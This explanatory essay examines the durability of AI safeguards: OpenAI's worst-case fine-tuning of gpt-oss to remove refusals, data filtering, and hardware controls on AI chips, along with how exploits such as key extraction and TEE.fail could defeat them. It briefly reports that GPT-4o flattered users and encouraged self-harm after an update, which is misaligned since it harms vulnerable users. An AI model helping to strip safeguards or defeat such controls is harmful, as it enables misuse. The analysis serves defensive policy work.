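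The numbers also call for caution. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing abilities during pretraining, notes that better-chosen attack settings have substantially reduced the durability reported for earlier safeguards. Hossain and colleagues didn't test filtered models, so much of the evidence for filtering comes from the people who built the filters, just as the early evidence for TAR came from its developers.

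### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

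They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in computer security, with hacking exercises.

Refusals can hide how capable a model is. One biology test asks for detailed written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, but the altered version scored higher than the experts. The altered version still scored below experts on tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures.

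Overall, the altered model was no more capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. Training in computer security hardly helped, because the original model had never refused those exercises and so refusals had not been hiding any ability. No version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

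OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk, partly because other open models were already about as capable in biology. OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what they could do, which would make the added risk even smaller. The weakness of this standard is that if every developer only has to show that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk too.

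OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. This made no clear difference, as the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering has to be thorough to work, since a model can apparently learn a fact from half as many texts.

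The test has a clear advantage over a count of fine-tuning steps because it measures what an attacker could achieve. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such an attack before release. But OpenAI's result applies only to gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best open models are about a year behind the best closed ones. Even if a model is harmless after the worst possible fine-tuning, its successor a year later may be much more capable.

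### Which vendor responses carry over

A developer can improve the protections in its next model, much as Nintendo fixed the Switches it had not yet made. Of the console makers' responses, this is the only one that works about as well for open models. It can put some pressure on attackers, because anyone who wants a new model's abilities has to deal with its new protections, just as anyone who wanted to play new PS3 games needed new firmware. But other companies release models too, and an attacker can choose the one with the weakest protection.

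A developer can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version on its servers, which fixed the problem for everyone. In 2026, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI can't change or withdraw those copies.

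Server bans fail too, because a model that someone runs on their own computer doesn't need to contact its developer at all.

Platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can remove altered versions to make them harder to find, but they first have to recognise them among a huge number of uploads. The public can already download thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers are developing methods to identify which model another was derived from, using only the weights. These methods could help platforms and courts enforce a licence, but they don't address copies that people share privately.

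A developer also cannot wait for old models to disappear. Consoles break and people replace their phones, but a model is a file that can be copied perfectly any number of times. An old model becomes less attractive as better ones appear, but it can still do everything it could when it was released.

This makes the time before release more important than it is for a console maker. A developer can start with a small group of users, or let the public use the model only through its servers, and see what people do with it. It can also keep part of the model on its servers and publish the rest, which resembles keeping a signing key out of the console. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how large it must be to stay secret. Users would also have to wait for data to travel to and from the servers for every word.

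### What a higher cost buys

Consoles offer the best argument for imperfect safeguards. The Xbox One's protection lasted most of the console's commercial life. Similarly, a safeguard that delays misuse of a model gives other people time to prepare, for instance by fixing software or improving defences against disease. Small obstacles also deter many people. Only about 1.4% of Wii consoles ran the main homebrew program, although the installation method was free and public.

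But Nintendo could tolerate 1.4%, because a console maker loses money in proportion to the number of pirates and so gains from every person who gives up on piracy. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, even one determined user getting past its protections may be too many.

Only one person also has to pay to alter a model, because others can download the result and use it as is. Altered PS3 firmware, which the console's signing keys made possible, could be shared in the same way, whereas every Switch owner has to run the exploit on their own console. If restoring the missing knowledge to a filtered model cost $50,000 and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would average $5 per person, and none of them would need to know how to train a model.

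However, someone has to retrain the filtered model first and be willing to publish it. Removing refusals takes little work, and many people want models without them for harmless reasons, so such versions are easy to find. Far fewer people have a reason to teach a model about biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble training data like theirs. A group with that expertise needs the model's help less, and if it plans to do harm, it has little reason to share the retrained model and attract attention. Filtering therefore probably protects best against lone beginners, as long as no expert does the work for them.

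AI may weaken that protection. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that an attacker may already have a model that can help with the engineering. In that case, a safeguard can no longer rely on the attacker's lack of skill and can only make the attack more expensive. Computing power was never the main expense in these attacks, so the remaining expense is good data. AI models that can find and organise scientific texts are likely to make that cheaper too.

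## Could AI chips enforce rules if their roots of trust can be broken?

AI chips could help enforce rules even if attackers can break their roots of trust, because breaking thousands of chips unnoticed is harder than breaking one. But the chips can't be the only safeguard against a government that holds them and has laboratories to attack them.

The rules are mainly US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Several research groups have proposed building enforcement into the chips. Such a chip might report its location, stop working without a current permit, or prove what it has computed. These features need the same parts as a console's secure boot, and hackers have broken each of those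 parts in at least one console or phone.

### What the proposals would build in

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would prevent the chip from running unless its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, was valid and up to date. It could also require an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A regulator could then stop renewing the licence of a smuggled chip.

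CNAS also wants users to be able to prove claims about their work, such as how much computation a training run used, without revealing private data. This depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep out even the machine's operator.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious version. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding them to AI chips to support international agreements. A later report in the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes a "guarantee processor" on the device that makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. A claim about what the chip will do is believable only if this processor can also stop the chip from doing otherwise.

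*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a limit on how many AI chips an owner can connect to each other, since training a large model takes many connected chips. The US research institute RAND has examined how chips could support monitoring, access control and enforcement, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

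CNAS argues that much of this technology is already in wide use, citing how iPhones block unauthorised apps. But when CNAS wrote this, checkm8 had been public for more than four years, and it let the owners of most older iPhones remove that restriction. CNAS does say, though, that companies would have to harden existing technology before anyone could rely on it against determined attackers.

### From power-on to a remote check

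A chip with an operating licence could work like this:

1. The boot ROM verifies the firmware's signature and starts it.
2. The firmware checks that the licence has a valid signature and hasn't expired. If the check fails, the chip doesn't run any work.
3. When the licence is due for renewal, a remote server sends the chip a random number. The chip replies with a signed message that contains this number, the chip's identity and a hash of its firmware. It signs with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number keeps the owner from sending an old reply again.
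4. The server verifies the signature, compares the hash with those of approved firmware, and issues a new licence.

The signed reply in step 3 is called attestation. NVIDIA already uses it in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. A program on the server signs evidence with certificates stored on the device, and NVIDIA's attestation service compares that evidence with reference values.

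Each part has a counterpart that failed in a console or phone:

| Part | Earlier failure | What a similar failure would allow on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | The Switch's USB bug; checkm8 | Running firmware that skips the licence check |
| Signed firmware | The PS3's signing keys; the old TSEC program that stayed valid on the Switch | Signing new firmware as the manufacturer, or going back to a faulty version |
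| Key inside the chip | plutooo's extraction of the TSEC's secrets | Making an ordinary computer pass for the chip |
| Attestation | Switch firmware 6.2.0, whose TSEC program read false register values | Making an altered chip pass for an unaltered one |

A boot ROM bug would do the most damage, because an attacker could load altered firmware and have the chip report the hash of the approved version. The remote server receives only the signed message, so it can't detect the alteration.

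The manufacturer must also keep its licence-signing key secret. Outsiders who obtained it could issue valid licences for every chip that trusts the key, without touching the chips' boot ROMs. This would repeat the PS3 failure on far more valuable hardware.

### Measuring where a chip is

Location checks are the simplest of these features and the closest to becoming law. The most promising type measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that answers after *t* milliseconds can be at most

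200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* kilometres

away. If the answer takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that this method is less precise than satellite positioning but much harder to fake. The institute also found that manufacturers could probably add it cheaply through software alone.

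Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared on-site, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and timing-based geolocation as ways to locate chips. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and geolocation met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than geolocation did. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

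The timing method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve a US company or an intermediary with ties to China.

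The timing method measures the distance to whatever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. A smuggler who had extracted the keys from a shipment of chips could put the keys on an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the chips to China. The computer's answers would arrive on time with valid signatures. The location check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

### Attestation keys taken from servers

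In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that attackers can take such keys from current servers. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, describes an attack on the TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server and equipment that costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The researchers put a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to record the data that passes through. The processor encrypts this data, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. If a piece of data has only a few possible values, the researchers can build what Intel (2025) calls a dictionary, which matches each encrypted value to the original. They used this method to recover secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

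Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before. According to SecurityWeek, they worked only on older DDR4 memory, whereas the new attack works on DDR5 and therefore against Intel's and AMD's latest protections.

The stolen keys belonged to the Intel and AMD processors, but they also undermined NVIDIA's protection for AI chips, which depends on the TEE on the server's main processor. With a stolen key, an attacker can run AI work outside any protection and still pass the checks. The Secure Enclave on some iPhones also failed because it relied on the main processor. An AI chip that has to enforce rules should be able to prove its state without help from the rest of the server.

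Intel replied that its protection still isn't meant to cover physical attacks of this type. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to release a fix. That position is reasonable if the TEE protects a customer who rents a server from a company that guards its own building. It doesn't work for export controls, where the suspected attacker is the company that runs the building. The official severity score for the Switch's USB bug had the same problem.

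CNAS had warned in January 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies typically aren't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

### An AI chip is worth a more expensive attack

Microsoft based its $600 threshold for the Xbox One on the price of games. The same reasoning gives a much higher figure for AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is about

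$300,000,000 / 8,000 = $37,500 per chip.

An ion-beam attack on one RP2350 microcontroller costs an estimated $9,600 to $14,400, about 26% to 38% of the price of one of these AI chips. Reading an AI chip would probably be harder because its parts are smaller. Designers still can't dismiss an attack just because it needs a laboratory and has to be repeated for every unit. A smuggler could easily afford $1,000 for equipment that can be reused on one server after another.

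### What is easier than with consoles

Game consoles are spread across millions of homes that nobody can inspect, but AI chips are most useful in large numbers, in data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. A regulator can count the chips in a building and look for signs of tampering. CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident as an intermediate step, so that opening one leaves a permanent mark. This should be easier than making them tamper-proof.

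Inspectors who arrive without warning might find an interposer in a server. If the attacker has already copied the key and removed the device, the inspectors would have to rely on a damaged seal or some other trace. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move the evidence first. Inspections also take staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the responsible US agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as having extremely constrained resources.

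Large numbers also make cheating harder to hide. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone notices the alteration of any given chip. The chance that nobody notices any of them is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% for 100 chips

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03% for 8,000 chips.

This assumes the chances are independent. If all 8,000 chips are in one building that inspectors can't enter, they may all escape notice. Still, regulators can tolerate a few altered chips more easily than many, because a few chips can't train a leading model. Tavenner says the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips equal only one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

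Expiring licences are another advantage. A banned Switch 2 still plays games offline, but an AI chip with a 30-day licence would stop within 30 days of its last renewal. A regulator could also require the latest firmware for renewal. CNAS notes that this would force owners to install security fixes, whereas PS3 owners could stay on old firmware.

Expiring licences don't help against a boot ROM exploit, since the attacker's firmware can skip the licence check. They do work against smugglers who haven't broken the chip, and against flaws that the manufacturer can fix with an update. The chip also needs a reliable way to measure time, or an owner could turn back its clock and keep using an expired licence.

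### What is harder than with consoles

The people who broke consoles mostly worked alone or in small groups. A government could hire many such people, give them laboratories and destroy hundreds of chips in the process. It would also have good reason to keep its method secret, as hexkyz and SciresM did with the TSEC flaw for almost two years.

A government can also refuse to let inspectors in. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper-evident seals can work against a company that cheats covertly and wants to keep buying chips. They are useless in an openly hostile country where inspectors can't check them, so chips there would have to be tamper-proof.

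A stolen key is more useful to an attacker if many chips share it. If every chip of a model contained the same attestation key, as with Siemens's S7-1500 controllers, an attacker who extracted it once could impersonate any number of chips. If each chip has its own key, the attacker has to extract a key from every chip they want to hide. Reusing one key for several chips is risky, because a server that keeps a register could detect what appears to be the same chip in two places and stop accepting it. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip register.

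A boot ROM bug would also stay in the chips already sold, which a data centre may use for years. A regulator could refuse to renew licences for the faulty model, but this would stop every honest customer from using it and would have no effect on chips whose owners had exploited the bug.

### Do built-in controls create a new weakness?

Anyone who gains control of a mechanism that can shut down a chip could misuse it. A hacker who broke into a licence server might stop data centres in many countries at once. A mistake could do the same, and would do more harm than the apparently mistaken Switch 2 bans of September 2026, because an unlicensed AI chip would not work at all.

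CNAS replies that on-chip governance doesn't require secret monitoring or insecure "back doors". Users would know about the licence and choose what to reveal when they verify a claim. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that timing checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. It adds that regulators could approve more exports if they could tell where the chips went.

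These replies answer the charge of spying better than the charge of adding a weakness, because a control can be public and still have a bug. The harm from a weakness depends on what the control can do. If someone breaks a location check that only sends reports, the regulator gets false reports but the chip keeps working. Breaking a system that can switch chips off may let an attacker stop other people's work. It makes sense to start with reporting and add the power to stop chips only after outsiders have tried to break the system. CNAS suggests a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, like the one Raspberry Pi offered for the RP2350.

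Designers can also avoid relying on one component. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that physical attacks on a firmware-based off-switch could target single points of failure. It proposes putting thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which would independently check for a current authorisation. An attacker who disabled one block would gain almost nothing. But if all the blocks trust the same verification key, one stolen signing key would satisfy them all. If they share a design flaw, one method might defeat every block. The paper mentions that a chip could require approval from several parties, in which case one stolen key would not be enough.

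### US law and industry practice in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on advanced AI chips exported from the United States. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed it that month and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

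NVIDIA seems to have been less doubtful in private. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that the company's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could carry it out. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), which relays an interview by MIT Technology Review, adds that NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm this.

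On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which it had introduced in 2025 as an optional tool. The service now covers more than 100,000 chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software judges location from server data and signal delay. NVIDIA will also continue to check at customers' sites that its products are where they should be.

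NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News. Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so older chips can't provide the same proof. A smuggler wouldn't install the software. The software can mainly confirm that honest companies still have their chips, and give investigators a reason to ask about those that stop reporting.

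Lawmakers have been trying since July to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the bills for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other two bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 4 it had not voted on this one.

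The law might not change the chips much. The March text quoted by Rehman gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. The department chooses which to require, but only from techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequately secure hardware, so the first rules will probably rely on audits and chips' existing security features.
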